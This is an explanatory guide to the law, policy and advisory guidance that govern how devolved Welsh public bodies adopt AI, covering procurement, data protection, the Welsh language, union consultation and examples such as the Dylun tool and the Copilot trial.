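# Guidance on using AI in Welsh public services

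## Which rules apply to a Welsh public body, and who issues them

The Welsh parliament, called the Senedd, and the Welsh Government are responsible for most public services in Wales, including hospitals, schools, social care and the work of councils. A body that works in one of these fields, such as a council or a health board, is a devolved public body. Many of these bodies already use artificial intelligence (AI). The Welsh Government's *AI Plan for Wales*, published in November 2025, lists examples that include software to support decisions in medical imaging and cancer diagnosis. In social care, staff use AI scribes, which record a conversation and draft notes from it. The Welsh Government and the Centre for Digital Public Services (CDPS), an advisory body that the government funded and has since absorbed, have issued guidance on using such tools responsibly.

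If a council wants AI scribes for its social workers, some of the rules that apply are law. UK data protection law applies because the recordings contain personal data. Employment law applies because the tool changes how staff work, and the Equality Act 2010 applies because it may serve some residents worse than others. The council also has specifically Welsh duties under the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, the Social Partnership and Public Procurement (Wales) Act 2023 and the Welsh language standards. All of these are general duties that bind the council whether or not it uses AI.

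All Welsh documents with AI in their titles are advisory, including the AI Plan, the CDPS guidance and the social care sector's AI guide. The guidance on technology at work from the Workforce Partnership Council, in which ministers, public employers and unions negotiate, is also advisory. A council breaks no law by disregarding this advice, but it may find it harder to show afterwards that it met its legal duties, since the advice covers many of the same matters.

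### Is AI policy reserved to London?

The Senedd can make law on any subject that the UK Parliament has not reserved for itself. Schedule 7A of the *Government of Wales Act 2006*, which took its present form in April 2018, lists the reserved matters. A provision of a Senedd Act that relates to a reserved matter is not law.

In its impact assessment for the AI Plan, the Welsh Government proposed no new legislation and said that "AI policy is reserved to the UK government". Taken literally, that is too broad. Schedule 7A, which lists the reserved matters, has no entry for AI or algorithms, although much AI regulation would fall under older subjects that it does list.

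| Reserved subject | What that could mean for AI | What the Senedd keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of personal data | Rules on putting people's records into an AI system | Nothing |
| Employment rights and industrial relations | Legal rights for staff whom software monitors or assesses | The subject of one 2014 Act on agricultural work |
| Product safety, liability and labelling | Standards that AI products must meet | Food and farm products |
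| Telecommunications and internet services | Rules for online AI services | Nothing |
| Equal opportunities | Changes to the Equality Act 2010 | Additional equality duties on devolved public bodies |
| Health professions | Professional rules for doctors and nurses who use AI | Regulation of social workers and social care staff |
| Public access to official information | Access to information that UK bodies hold | Access to most information that Welsh public authorities hold |

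The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk and bans those in the highest. The Senedd almost certainly could not pass a Welsh version, because it would cover product safety, data protection and employment, which are reserved to the UK Parliament. If that is what the Welsh Government meant, it was right.

For a council or health board, though, the right-hand column matters more, as do two general provisions near the end of the schedule. These let the Senedd give devolved authorities duties about procurement, and give anyone except a court duties about the Welsh language. On that reading, the Senedd could probably require public bodies to publish a register of their AI systems, or to check a tool for unequal effects before buying it. It could probably also require a council's chatbot to work as well in Welsh as in English. Ministers proposed none of this in 2025. Wales therefore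 lacks its own AI law partly by choice, although the impact assessment attributes this to limits on Welsh powers.

Wales has even more freedom when it acts without legislating. Whoever runs a service also decides which tools its staff use, on what terms to buy them and what advice to give about them. On 20 November 2026, for example, the UK government's Department for Education and Department of Health and Social Care jointly issued *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), non-statutory guidance for councils that provide children's and adults' social care. Its web page is labelled "Applies to England" because the Welsh Government is responsible for social care in Wales. The two departments could have addressed social workers in Cardiff as well if AI policy as such belonged to the UK government.

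Wales already had an equivalent, the *AI Guide for social care in Wales*, which the workforce regulator Social Care Wales launched in July 2025. It takes a reader who is thinking of buying a tool through four steps: understanding the need, finding people with the right expertise, preparing the data and using the tool responsibly. A year later Social Care Wales added an animation and a set of posters, described in *New resources to help you put our AI guide for social care into practice* (2026). A Welsh council can borrow ideas from the English document, but the document has no standing in Wales.

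### From the Digital Strategy to the AI Plan

Welsh policy on AI grew out of policy on digital services. The Digital Strategy for Wales dates from 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. It aimed to improve people's lives through collaboration, innovation and better public services.

Principles for AI came in February 2025, when the Welsh Government (2025) put four of them on a web page. AI should be:

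- ethical, trustworthy and in line with the values and interests of the people of Wales
- inclusive and beneficial for everyone, especially the most vulnerable
- innovative, collaborative and supportive of research
- transparent, accountable and under proper oversight

Almost anyone would agree with these principles, so they give a health board little help in choosing between two products. The page referred readers to the CDPS guidance for more practical help. It also described the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a UK template for publishing details of algorithmic tools. The Welsh Government uses this template for its own systems. The AI Plan later reduced the principles to four adjectives: ethical, empathetic, enterprising and effective.

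The plan itself has four "pillars". Economic growth covers investment, research and data centres. Educating Wales covers schools and skills, including training for public servants and possibly an AI college for them. Equitable delivery is about fairness, inclusion and the Welsh language. The pillar that bears most directly on public services is excellence and trust, under which the Welsh Government undertook, among other things, to:

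- write guidance for councils and arm's-length bodies on how to deploy AI
- find out what AI the Welsh public sector is using, and keep a register of it
- evaluate the AI scribes already in use
- provide a shared platform on which public bodies can test tools
- investigate a chatbot for StatsWales, its statistics service
- work with the UK government on making its AI tools available in Wales

Few of these were new. Rebecca Evans (2025), then Cabinet Secretary for Economy, Energy and Planning, had announced a very similar list on 18 September. She had allocated funding to the projects, each of which was to produce a report on lessons learned. The government was presumably referring mostly to these projects when it wrote that "some of the immediate actions" in the plan had funding. None of the actions under excellence and trust has a deadline.

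The impact assessment is more explicit than the plan about what partial funding means. Without new money, any investment in AI has to come out of existing budgets, and the Welsh Government expects public bodies to weigh the gains against the "disinvestment" elsewhere. A council making a business case for AI scribes therefore has to identify what it would stop paying for. Public bodies, charities, industry and universities are also expected to draw up their own implementation plans, which are to cover timetables, measures of progress and the handling of risk.

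The Welsh Government's firmest commitment is its promise to "require" that AI adoption in public services be accountable and transparent. It ruled out new legislation, so it is unclear how it will do this. Ministers can attach conditions to grants and set priorities for the bodies they fund, but councils are harder to instruct because they answer to their own voters. Until ministers impose a duty or a funding condition, the promise is closer to an expectation than a requirement.

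### What the Future Generations Act adds

The Welsh Government says the Well-being of Future Generations Act makes its approach to AI unique. According to its plan, the Act means that every decision to adopt AI must take account of the effect on future generations.

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 applies to an individual AI purchase indirectly, through the well-being objectives the purchase is meant to serve. Audit Wales' *Setting of well-being objectives at the Centre for Digital Public Services* (2026) explains that public bodies under the Act must set these objectives using the "sustainable development principle", which means meeting present needs without leaving future generations unable to meet theirs. The principle has five ways of working: thinking long term, preventing problems, integrating aims, collaborating, and involving the people affected. The Auditor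 General examines how well each body has applied the principle in setting its objectives.

That still gives a council useful questions to ask. If it wants a chatbot to answer housing enquiries, the long-term question is whether it will keep enough trained staff to take over when the chatbot fails, and the involvement question is whether it has consulted tenants, including those who never go online. A council that considered only data protection law would not necessarily ask either question.

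CDPS is the best available example of how much the Act affects a public body in practice. It came under the Act in June 2024 and published its first objectives in March 2025, a day before the deadline. Audit Wales found that it had involved its staff well and had considered future trends. But its board played no part and never approved the final objectives. CDPS did not consult the public or most of its partners, kept the objectives separate from its main strategic priorities, and had no measures of progress. When the auditors asked how it took account of equality impacts, they received no information.

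This fairly high-level review did not look at the quality of the AI guidance. Still, the record is awkward for an organisation whose job was to advise others on good practice. The review resulted in a six-page letter. Crompton would have made formal recommendations if CDPS had not been about to cease to exist.

### Who does what

Evans announced the end of CDPS in the same September 2025 statement as the AI projects. The Welsh Government had set up an Office for AI that summer to build its own expertise, so it had two teams working on overlapping problems. Evans argued that bringing CDPS into the government would reduce complexity and duplication and put the people who shape policy alongside those who deliver it.

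On 1 April 2026, CDPS, the Office for AI and the government's digital policy staff became a single directorate, Digital Public Services Wales. Its leaders, Jones, Green and Hunt, wrote in *A new chapter for digital public services in Wales* that they expected existing work to continue, including the Service Manual for Wales (the online guidance for people who build public services), service assessments, training courses and advice on AI. A public body that used to go to CDPS for help should now go to the directorate. Within the directorate, the Office for AI, under deputy director Mark Jones, coordinates the AI Plan.

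*#5 Ionawr/January* (2026), an issue of the newsletter Transform Wales, complained that months after the merger was announced, there was still no public news of what it would mean in practice. It called for such decisions to be "made in public, not behind closed doors".

The merger also raises a question about independence, because the people who write AI guidance for public bodies now work for the ministers who want those bodies to adopt AI. A civil servant is less free than an outside adviser to tell a council that a favoured tool is not worth buying. But the loss is smaller than it may seem, because the Welsh Government funded CDPS, and CDPS's last operational plan followed priorities that ministers had set in a remit letter.

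Two advisory groups exist alongside the directorate, and neither can give orders to a public body. The Strategic AI Advisory Group advises ministers. Under the Welsh Government's terms of reference, it is a non-statutory panel of unpaid members who serve in a personal capacity, meet at least three or four times a year and declare conflicts of interest. The chair invites members and regularly reviews the membership, and the Welsh Government is to publish summaries of the group's meetings on its website.

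The members include Shavanah Taj of the Wales TUC, the academic Gina Neff, and the head of Microsoft UK's cloud and AI platforms for the public sector. The terms describe the members as independent, but the chair is the minister they advise.

The cross-public-sector AI Leadership Group consists mainly of senior officials, who share practice and support adoption. Its listed members at the time of the AI Plan included three councils (Caerphilly, Neath Port Talbot and Rhondda Cynon Taf), the Welsh Local Government Association, Public Health Wales and the Future Generations Commissioner, but no health boards. Health boards have a separate source of advice, the AI Health and Social Care Advisory Group (formerly the AI Commission for Health and Social Care).

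### Since the May 2026 election

The ministers who wrote the AI Plan are no longer in office. After the Senedd election of May 2026, Plaid Cymru's leader, Rhun ap Iorwerth, formed a minority government, the first Welsh Government without a Labour leader (Tevye Markson, Civil Service World). Its cabinet first met on 18 May (Welsh Government, 2026).

AI was not among the Welsh Government's opening priorities. Its First 100 Days Plan mentions neither AI nor the AI Plan, though it includes plenty of digital work: a "digitally enabled" Cabinet Office, an audit of health data, and a ten-year programme for Digital Health and Care Wales, the NHS body for digital services. The chapters on health, the economy and schools in its later progress report do not mention AI either. Nation.Cymru's *Welsh Government sets out four-year plan* (2026) highlighted commitments on NHS waiting lists, the cost of living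 and better-paid jobs from the full Programme for Government, which ap Iorwerth launched on 22 September.

A public body can reasonably treat the AI Plan as inherited policy until ministers replace it, since being left out of a hundred-day plan does not repeal it. Some of the work has clearly continued. Nation.Cymru's *Welsh Government partners with AI firm to advance Welsh-language AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the government agreed to supply data, resources and expertise to the AI company Cosine, to improve how its Lumen model handles Welsh. This fits the AI Plan's promise to give AI developers better Welsh-language data. The Future Generations framework also has a minister in charge, Dafydd Trystan Davies. His Welsh Government profile lists it alongside "One Wales Public Service", the party's project for bringing public services closer together.

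The position of the Strategic AI Advisory Group is less certain because its terms of reference name Evans as chair, and her old post does not exist in the new cabinet.

Welsh ministers are also pressing the UK government for a new Wales Bill, which could change which matters are reserved. In the First 100 Days Plan they ask for powers over rail and welfare, but not over data protection, employment or product safety. Most AI regulation stays with the UK government because those three subjects are reserved.

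## Deciding whether to use AI and checking a tool

The Service Manual for Wales contains the main Welsh advice on deciding whether a council needs an AI tool and whether a particular product is good enough. Mark Say reported in *Service Manual for Wales goes live* that CDPS launched the manual as an early version with two sections, one on user research and testing and the other on using AI in the public sector.

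CDPS also wrote shorter advice for organisations that want to start at once. Peter Thomas, its head of AI, presented nine recommendations in *First steps in AI Governance* (2025). A version for schools, the Centre for Digital Public Services' *Artificial intelligence*, is on the Welsh Government's education website, Hwb. It is an adaptation of guidance for the wider public sector, and it also has nine main recommendations, so they are probably the same ones in school form:

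- list the AI tools that people already use
- set up a varied group to advise on AI
- help staff understand AI and its limits
- question the need for each new tool
- follow the established Welsh guidance
- give named roles responsibility for AI
- explain the use of AI to the people it affects
- find an outside "critical friend" to check the plans
- keep training staff

Much of the Welsh advice comes from UK documents. Socitm, a professional body for public sector technology staff, lists a CDPS page called "Planning and preparing for artificial intelligence implementation". CDPS probably modelled it on the UK Government document of the same title, which belongs to a collection from 2019, before ChatGPT. CDPS's online course *Artificial Intelligence (AI) fundamentals* refers learners to the UK Government's more recent *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025), which sets principles for UK departments.

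The Government Digital Service's *Guidance for AI adoption* says that devolved governments decide how such guidance applies in their own areas. A Welsh council can therefore treat the Playbook as good but non-binding advice. Welsh guidance mostly adds points about the Welsh language, future generations and agreement with unions. CDPS also tells schools to ask whether a tool "understands Wales" and how it affects the environment.

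### Starting with the problem

CDPS suggests that schools considering any new tool ask, "Do we need this tool now? or at all?" It also suggests that they compare the tool with simpler alternatives and pilot it only once they have clear criteria for success.

Public bodies are under pressure to skip this. In Audit Wales' podcast *AI and Public Services* (2026), Thomas described organisations that look for shortcuts, asking what the minimum is and whether they can simply trust what a supplier sells them. He thinks they cannot. He also pointed to robotic process automation, which has saved several Welsh organisations a great deal of time. It is ordinary software that carries out fixed steps on a screen, not AI.

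The Welsh Government's work on Dylun is an example of how to define a problem. Dylun is an in-house tool that uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to simplify drafts for the government's website. According to the government's public record of the tool, *Dylun*, senior officials often approve a draft before the content designers, who edit for clarity, have seen it. The designers then make changes, and the draft has to go back for approval.

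The government considered three alternatives. It could carry on as before, but the designers were overstretched. It could give the model more of the editing, but the quality might suffer. It could use an off-the-shelf product such as Microsoft Copilot, but the government's developers wanted to choose between models and control the prompts. A fourth option, showing drafts to the designers before senior officials saw them, does not appear in the record. That would not have reduced the designers' workload, but it might have removed some repeat approvals without any AI.

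Most councils buying a generative AI product will use ready-made models, as Dylun's developers did, and won't train anything. Their next step is to prepare the data the tool reads when it answers. Thomas worries about staff who build their own AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) and leave them answering from a policy that has since changed. A council with a housing chatbot needs someone to update its source pages whenever the rules on allocating homes change.

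### Who answers for the tool

Thomas tells an invented story about a junior doctor who finds an app that helps to diagnose skin cancer. At the end of a long shift, the doctor tries it on a couple of patients, and it classes a mark as harmless that turns out to be cancer. The hospital's chief executive did not know anyone was using the app. The list of tools already in use comes first because people cannot be accountable for tools they do not know about.

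Thomas does not want public bodies to build a new layer of management for AI. Most already have a data protection officer, a risk committee and a senior information risk owner, the executive responsible for how the organisation handles information. CDPS suggests that in a school the head teacher could be the senior information risk owner, while the digital lead looks after particular sets of information. The advisory group makes recommendations to the school's leaders, who decide. CDPS's own group has eight members and meets monthly, according to the Digital Sharing Hub's *Resources*, a library CDPS set up for public bodies to exchange documents.

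The UK Government's *Using artificial intelligence (AI) in services* sets a good test of accountability in practice. The service owner must understand the technology and its risks, and someone on the team must be able to explain how the service uses AI.

Neither the law nor CDPS specifies who signs off every check. The third column of this table lists a sensible choice for a typical council, though a council could divide the work differently.

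| Check | What to have in writing | Who answers for it | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | The problem, the alternatives and the criteria for success | The head of the service | Nobody can say what the tool should improve |
| Data protection | A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) | The senior information risk owner, on the data protection officer's advice | Staff start using the tool before anyone has traced where the data goes |
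| Security | The supplier's answers on storage and access | The senior information risk owner | Information leaves the council's systems without approval |
| Equality | An equality impact assessment | The director responsible for the service | One group gets more errors or complains more often |
| Welsh language | Test results from competent Welsh speakers | The head of the service, with the Welsh language officer | Welsh speakers get replies in English, or worse answers |
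| Transparency | A published record of the tool | A named senior owner | Residents cannot find out that the council uses AI |

### Data protection and security

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is a written assessment of the risks that a use of personal data poses to people, made before the work begins. UK law requires one when the risk is likely to be high. Dave Teague, speaking for the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, goes further in the Audit Wales podcast and expects one for any new or changed use of personal data. An AI scribe that records social workers' visits to families would need a DPIA by either standard.

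The assessment covers what the tool collects, where the data goes, who could be harmed and how the body will reduce the risks. Teague also asks whether a less intrusive method would work. For example, instead of recording a visit with a scribe, the social worker could dictate a note afterwards, so that nobody records the family's voices. If a high risk remains that the council cannot reduce, it must consult the ICO before it starts.

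The supplier has to provide much of the information. Teague would ask how the system was trained, what personal data it uses, and whether the data that staff enter stays within the organisation's own systems. These questions also cover much of the security check. If a council cannot get answers, it cannot complete its DPIA properly and has a good reason not to buy the tool.

Some organisations are considering running AI models on their own equipment to keep data in-house. Thomas sees the privacy appeal, but points out that outsiders would find it harder to know what the models were doing.

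Public bodies can draw on existing material when they assess an AI tool. One Welsh council let CDPS share a slightly redacted version of the council's DPIA for Microsoft Copilot on the Digital Sharing Hub, which also links to the ICO's AI risk toolkit. Copying another council's assessment has limits because it describes that council's data and settings. A DPIA for drafting office emails would be little use for a tool that listens to child protection visits.

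A DPIA can also come too late. Hywel Dda University Health Board's *Data Protection Impact Assessment Assurance Report* of January 2026 explains that a DPIA should come before a new project or system. By July, Hywel Dda was fixing problems in its own process. It had trained project managers, was reviewing how it identifies projects that need a DPIA, and was planning to track each DPIA from stage to stage. These remedies suggest that some projects had reached the data protection team late. Teague recommends keeping the DPIA open for the life of a project and publishing the findings to build trust.

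### Bias and equality

Data protection law has a principle of fairness, which Teague describes as using data in ways that people would reasonably expect and that do not unjustifiably harm them. He says that where a system makes automated decisions, a person must be meaningfully involved and people must be able to ask for a review.

Under Welsh equality regulations made in 2011, public bodies must assess how a proposed policy or practice is likely to affect people with protected characteristics such as age, disability and race. They must publish a report if the likely effect is substantial. Giving every social worker an AI scribe would surely count as a change of practice. The Welsh Government wrote an equality impact assessment for its own Copilot trial and consulted union representatives on it, according to Apolitical's *Welsh Government's AI trial*.

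An assessment like this depends on the testing behind it. A tool can have a good average error rate and still work badly for a few people. Few suppliers will have checked for this with Welsh voices, so a council could try an AI scribe on recordings of older people, people with speech impairments and people with different Welsh accents, then count the errors for each group.

### Testing a tool's Welsh

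More than 130 organisations must meet Welsh language standards, legal duties that the Welsh Language Commissioner enforces. Each organisation's compliance notice lists the standards that apply to it. These standards still apply in full when an organisation uses AI. Osian Llywelyn, the Deputy Commissioner, said in Audit Wales' *Artificial Intelligence and the Welsh Language Part 2* (2026) that "the standard is the standard", however much services have changed since 2016.

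The Welsh Language Commissioner's *Artificial Intelligence and the Welsh language* (2025) lists uses of AI that are likely to break the standards:

| Type of standard | Uses likely to break it |
|---|---|
| Service delivery | English-only chatbots and voice systems; machine translation that no person reviews |
| Policy making | Data analysis or predictions that ignore effects on the Welsh language |
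| Operational | AI training for staff in English only; recruitment tools that are biased against Welsh speakers |
| Record keeping | Records that do not show which language someone used |

Machine translation is acceptable if a competent person checks it. The Commissioner also sees benefits in AI, including Welsh captions and text-to-speech. But some organisations told the Commissioner in 2024 that they could not use AI in certain situations because the technology did not support Welsh.

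The Commissioner found that many large language models handle Welsh well, but suppliers sometimes switch the language off. Some chatbots on platforms such as WhatsApp reply in Welsh at first and then say that they do not support it. Even if the underlying model handles Welsh well, a council therefore needs to test the finished product with the settings that residents will use.

The Commissioner wants organisations to test AI systems in Welsh before putting them into service. Testing before signing the contract is better, because the supplier still has a reason to fix problems. A council testing a housing chatbot could collect real enquiries in both languages, including everyday Welsh from the north and the south, and have Welsh speakers compare the answers. Some test conversations should run for several turns and switch language halfway.

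The Commissioner wants Welsh that is correct and natural but deliberately does not define this, because it depends on the service and its users, so there is no official pass mark. The policy recommends review by competent Welsh speakers, comparison with recognised language standards, and feedback from users. That is reasonable, but two councils could reach opposite conclusions about the same product. A council should also ask the supplier what Welsh text the model was trained on, and consider the risk if it gets no clear answer.

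After launch, the Commissioner plans periodic audits of how organisations use AI. The policy is precautionary, so a council should keep its test results.

### Buying the tool

These checks give a council questions to ask and conditions to put in the contract, but Wales has lacked a standard way to buy AI. Life Sciences Hub Wales, which promotes innovation in health and care, hired the law firm TLT to map how the Welsh public sector buys AI, identify gaps and recommend a framework, according to the tender website Stotles.

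Adam Cantwell-Corn's toolkit, *Worker voice in public sector procurement of digital and AI systems*, treats procurement as a way to pursue fair work and the well-being goals in the Future Generations Act, as well as value for money.

### Publishing a record

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), the UK template for documenting algorithmic tools, is mandatory for UK central government and some of its arm's-length bodies, according to the National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026). Welsh bodies do not have to use it, but Thomas says it is recommended in Wales for tools that organisations use with the public.

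The only Welsh record that is easy to find is the one for Dylun, which the Welsh Government published on 11 July 2025. There may be others, but a resident would struggle to find them. This is poor, given that AI is, as Thomas says, already very widespread in Welsh public services.

The Dylun record starts with a short description and a contact address. A longer part names the team and the senior responsible owner, the Head of Data and Geography, and explains how the tool works. An author submits a draft, and the model rewrites it in simpler language. The author checks that nothing is missing and that the meaning hasn't changed, and sees the reading level of both versions. The tool also suggests relevant points from the government's style guide. Finally, a professional content designer edits the text and decides whether to approve it.

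The record names the four models under test, from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, and three ways of judging them:

- the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates how hard a text is to read from the length of its words and sentences
- BERTScore, which compares two texts to see whether the meaning has survived
- human review for accuracy and readability

The Welsh Government applies the same measures to the tool's output and to drafts that its content designers have edited by hand, to find out whether the tool is worth developing. This is good practice because a model's score is hard to interpret without a human score to compare it with.

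The main risks in the record are that the model invents information and that users trust it too readily. To address these, the government warns users and has both a subject expert and a content designer approve each text. It had also completed the UK's Data Ethics Framework, a set of questions about using data responsibly, and a DPIA screening, a short check on whether a full data protection impact assessment is needed. The UK Government has since replaced that framework with its *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, so a body starting now should use the new one.

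The record also has gaps. It contains no test scores because the tool was still in development, and the page lists none of the updates the government promised after testing. There is no mention of an equality impact assessment and no explanation of how Dylun handles Welsh, even though the government's website is bilingual and Flesch–Kincaid was designed for English. The UK template has no heading for how a tool handles Welsh, so a Welsh body that wants a useful record should add its Welsh test results.

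Dylun is also an easy test of transparency because the public never uses it directly. Residents would learn much more about decisions that affect them from a record for an AI scribe that drafts social work assessments.

In January 2026, CDPS began an all-Wales survey to gather information for a register of how public bodies use AI. Thomas presented it mainly as a way for public servants to learn from one another. Unless the government publishes the register, it will not inform the public as the ATRS does.

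### Extra checks in health and social care

Before buying a tool, a health board also has to check whether it is a medical device. Under the UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002, that depends largely on what the manufacturer intends it for. Software for diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease is generally a device, and the manufacturer must meet safety requirements and register it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The skin cancer app in Thomas's story would almost certainly qualify as a device.

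AI scribes are harder to classify. One that only transcribes a consultation probably falls outside the rules, and one that suggests a diagnosis probably falls within them. A tool that writes a clinical summary is a less clear case, because a doctor may act on the summary without checking the transcript. The health board should get the supplier's classification in writing, check it against the MHRA's register, and make sure staff use the product only for its stated purpose.

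For help with these rules, the Welsh Government points to the AI and Digital Regulations Service, an online guide for people who develop or buy AI for health and care. The AI Commission for Health and Social Care (now the AI Health and Social Care Advisory Group) supports the service's guidance, but it only advises and does not approve products.

The Care Quality Commission, one of the four bodies behind the service, inspects only in England. A Welsh health board can use the service for device rules but needs to ask Healthcare Inspectorate Wales about inspection. *A buyer's guide to AI in health and care* (Joshi and Cushnan, 2020), an older document from England, has ten questions for buyers. They may still be useful, but the guide predates today's generative AI.

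Social care has less protection of this kind. An AI scribe that drafts a care assessment usually has no medical purpose, so the medical device rules do not apply and no regulator checks the product before it goes on sale. This makes the council's own checks more important. A council that follows the Welsh sector's AI guide, which the consultancy CACI wrote for Social Care Wales with funding from the AI Commission, still has to test the product itself.

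## Consulting staff and setting rules for everyday use

A council should talk to its staff about an AI tool before signing the contract. Staff know the work better than the supplier does, and the law sometimes requires the council to involve their unions. In Wales, the practice of government, employers and unions settling workplace matters together is called social partnership.

### What the law requires

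The *Social Partnership and Public Procurement (Wales) Act 2023* made part of this practice a legal duty. So far as is reasonable, a public body must "seek consensus or compromise" with its recognised trade unions when it sets its well-being objectives under the Future Generations Act and when it makes strategic decisions about how to meet them. A body without a recognised union must involve other staff representatives. In each case, the body must consult them while its plans are still taking shape and give them enough information and time to respond.

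The duty took effect in April 2024. According to the Welsh Government's explanatory notes, it does not apply to day-to-day decisions. Giving AI scribes to every social worker to meet an objective on social care would probably count as strategic, while changing the rota software in one care home probably would not. Under the Act, a council that has genuinely sought agreement with unions can go ahead without it.

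Each body must report every year on how it has complied. Its unions must agree the report, or the body must explain why they have not. The report goes to the Social Partnership Council, a national body chaired by the First Minister. The Welsh Government's *Frequently Asked Questions in relation to the Social Partnership duty* (2025) does not prescribe the steps a body should take. A council that is unsure whether an AI purchase is strategic therefore has no official test to apply, and would be safer consulting anyway.

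### Software that manages people

The Workforce Partnership Council's *Managing technology that manages people* (2024) advises employers to do more than the Act requires. It is for managers and worker representatives in all devolved public bodies, and covers algorithmic management, the use of software to allocate, monitor or assess people's work. This includes any partly automated system that makes or supports decisions about staff, whether or not it uses AI. Examples are programs that sort job applications, plan shifts or track productivity.

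One of its examples comes from Caerphilly, where home care workers carry handheld devices that record their routes and timings. The records make schedules more accurate, and unions helped to resolve concerns that managers could also use them to watch staff too closely.

The Workforce Partnership Council says all devolved bodies "should" follow the guidance because employers, unions and the government have endorsed it. Writing for the Wales TUC in *Guidance on using AI and algorithmic management in the Welsh public sector*, Ceri Williams makes the more modest claim that unions and public bodies have a mandate to "adapt and adopt" it. The guidance also refers to a legal duty to work in social partnership on managing the workforce, a broader duty than the one in the Act.

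Darron Dupre of the union UNISON asked for an easier version, according to the minutes of the Workforce Partnership Council's November 2024 meeting. A year later the council published a much shorter text, also called *Managing Technology that Manages People*. The Welsh Government divides the approach into checks, implementation and evaluation, and the main questions fit under those three headings:

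| Stage | Questions for managers and unions to settle |
|---|---|
| Checks before adoption | Which systems already help to manage staff? Does the problem need a technological solution? Are the IT, the data and the workforce ready? Which uses should we rule out? What happens when the supplier's contract ends? |
| Implementation | Which senior manager is responsible? Can that manager overrule the system or stop it safely? Who needs training? Which decisions need a person's active involvement? |
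| Review afterwards | Does the system do what we bought it for? How has it changed working conditions? Do the safeguards work? Have new risks appeared? Are the results of bias checks satisfactory? |

The checks start with an audit of existing systems, which should produce a register that all staff can read. If the audit finds a system that managers never discussed with unions, the two sides should take it through the same steps as a new system.

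Employers and unions can also agree on uses to rule out. The Workforce Partnership Council suggests ruling out emotion recognition, biometric surveillance, invasive monitoring, and systems that predict whether workers will enforce their legal rights. It also suggests not automating any part of a disciplinary process or a capability process, which deals with poor performance. These are only suggestions, so an employer and its unions would need to turn them into a local agreement.

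Before adopting a system, they should assess its effects on data protection, equality and work, including whether it could speed up work too much or erode staff skills. The project should continue only if employers and unions both find the remaining risks acceptable. On paper, this gives unions something close to a veto, which they lack under the Act. Employers under pressure to save money may be reluctant to honour it.

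Union representatives may need training or outside advice to judge a technical product. The full guidance asks employers to consider the time and money this would take, but the short version says they should provide both.

During implementation, the responsible senior manager is the "human in command". This person needs to understand the system's output and know about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. A "human in the loop" should also be actively involved in any decision that significantly affects an individual. For example, if software ranks job applicants, a recruiter should look at the applications and be free to reject the ranking.

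Employers and unions may agree extra rights for workers. The most useful is probably the right to a personal explanation of any significant decision that relied on the system, before the decision takes effect. The worker can then point out a mistake while it is still easy to correct.

Afterwards, worker representatives should have periodic access to the system to examine the decisions it has supported. The employer must be willing to pause or stop using it if the risks become unmanageable. The short version recommends agreeing, before anyone uses a system, how to audit it, because a council can't tell whether new rota software has increased overtime unless it has kept the earlier figures.

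The guidance does not explicitly cover staff who use generative AI in their own work, which is a large gap. It therefore mostly excludes an AI scribe that drafts a social worker's notes, though it would apply if managers used the recordings to compare social workers' output. For generative AI, the Workforce Partnership Council refers employers to its older Principles for Digitalisation, which cover employee voice, secure job changes, progression, health and workers' rights. The TUC found that union representatives at a workshop had never heard of the council's digital principles.

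### What 13 workers knew about AI

A companion study, the Workforce Partnership Council's *Using artificial intelligence at work*, was meant to benchmark how well the Welsh public sector workforce understands AI. Researchers interviewed four people online in August 2024 and collected nine written questionnaires by early September. They approached some of the 13 participants directly and found others through LinkedIn. The participants included a nurse practitioner, a teacher, a council audit manager and several people in digital jobs.

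Ten of the 13 mentioned ChatGPT or generative AI when asked for examples of AI. All nine people who filled in the questionnaire had heard of machine learning and generative AI, and eight knew the term "prompts". Only three had heard of neural networks, the technology underlying most modern AI.

A health board cannot use these figures to estimate what share of its staff understands AI. The sample is tiny, and people who answer a LinkedIn post about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. The researchers acknowledge both problems. The figures are also a poor benchmark, because a later survey could produce quite different results just by asking a more typical group of people.

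The comments are more useful than the counts. One participant described a whole team sharing a single laptop. Another complained that IT staff and managers design new systems without the people who will use them. A third said a minute taker still had to correct AI-generated minutes. A council could ask its own staff about all three problems before buying anything.

The researchers recommended regular, larger surveys and more training. The Social Partnership Council's *Proposals for next steps on AI* asked members to focus on workforce skills and set up a group to choose a specific area. Better training would help, but it would not solve the problem of the shared laptop.

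### How the Welsh Government consulted on Copilot

The Welsh Government's trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Teams, is the most detailed Welsh example of consultation on generative AI. The trial began in September 2023 with an early access programme of 300 licences. In a January 2024 board paper, officials reported that 290 staff were testing Copilot and that early feedback was good, particularly from disabled and neurodivergent people.

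In a case study from January 2026, the Welsh Government describes the unions' role in its trial of Copilot. Nearly 1,500 staff took part between September and December 2024, as part of a trial across UK government. The unions helped to decide who would get licences, and the government reserved some for neurodivergent staff and people who needed workplace adjustments. Union representatives received Copilot before the trial began and joined the online channel where users posted feedback. They also saw survey data early and helped to interpret it and decide what to do next.

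This went well beyond asking unions to comment on a finished plan. It also went beyond the 2023 Act, which requires Welsh ministers to consult the Social Partnership Council on strategic decisions, but not the unions that represent their own staff. However, the case study is the employer's own account. It reports that unions praised the process, but doesn't quote them or give an example of a decision that changed because of their advice.

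The case study also claims "notable gains in productivity" but gives no figures. The nearest thing to an underlying evaluation is the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), which covers the wider trial of 20,000 employees in 12 organisations. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, though 17% noticed no clear saving. There are no separate results for Wales.

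The 26-minute figure is an estimate based on a survey in which users chose a range for the time they thought they saved, and the evaluators generally took the midpoint. Just over a third of those with licences answered the survey (7,115 people), and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. The evaluators could not establish how people spent the time they saved.

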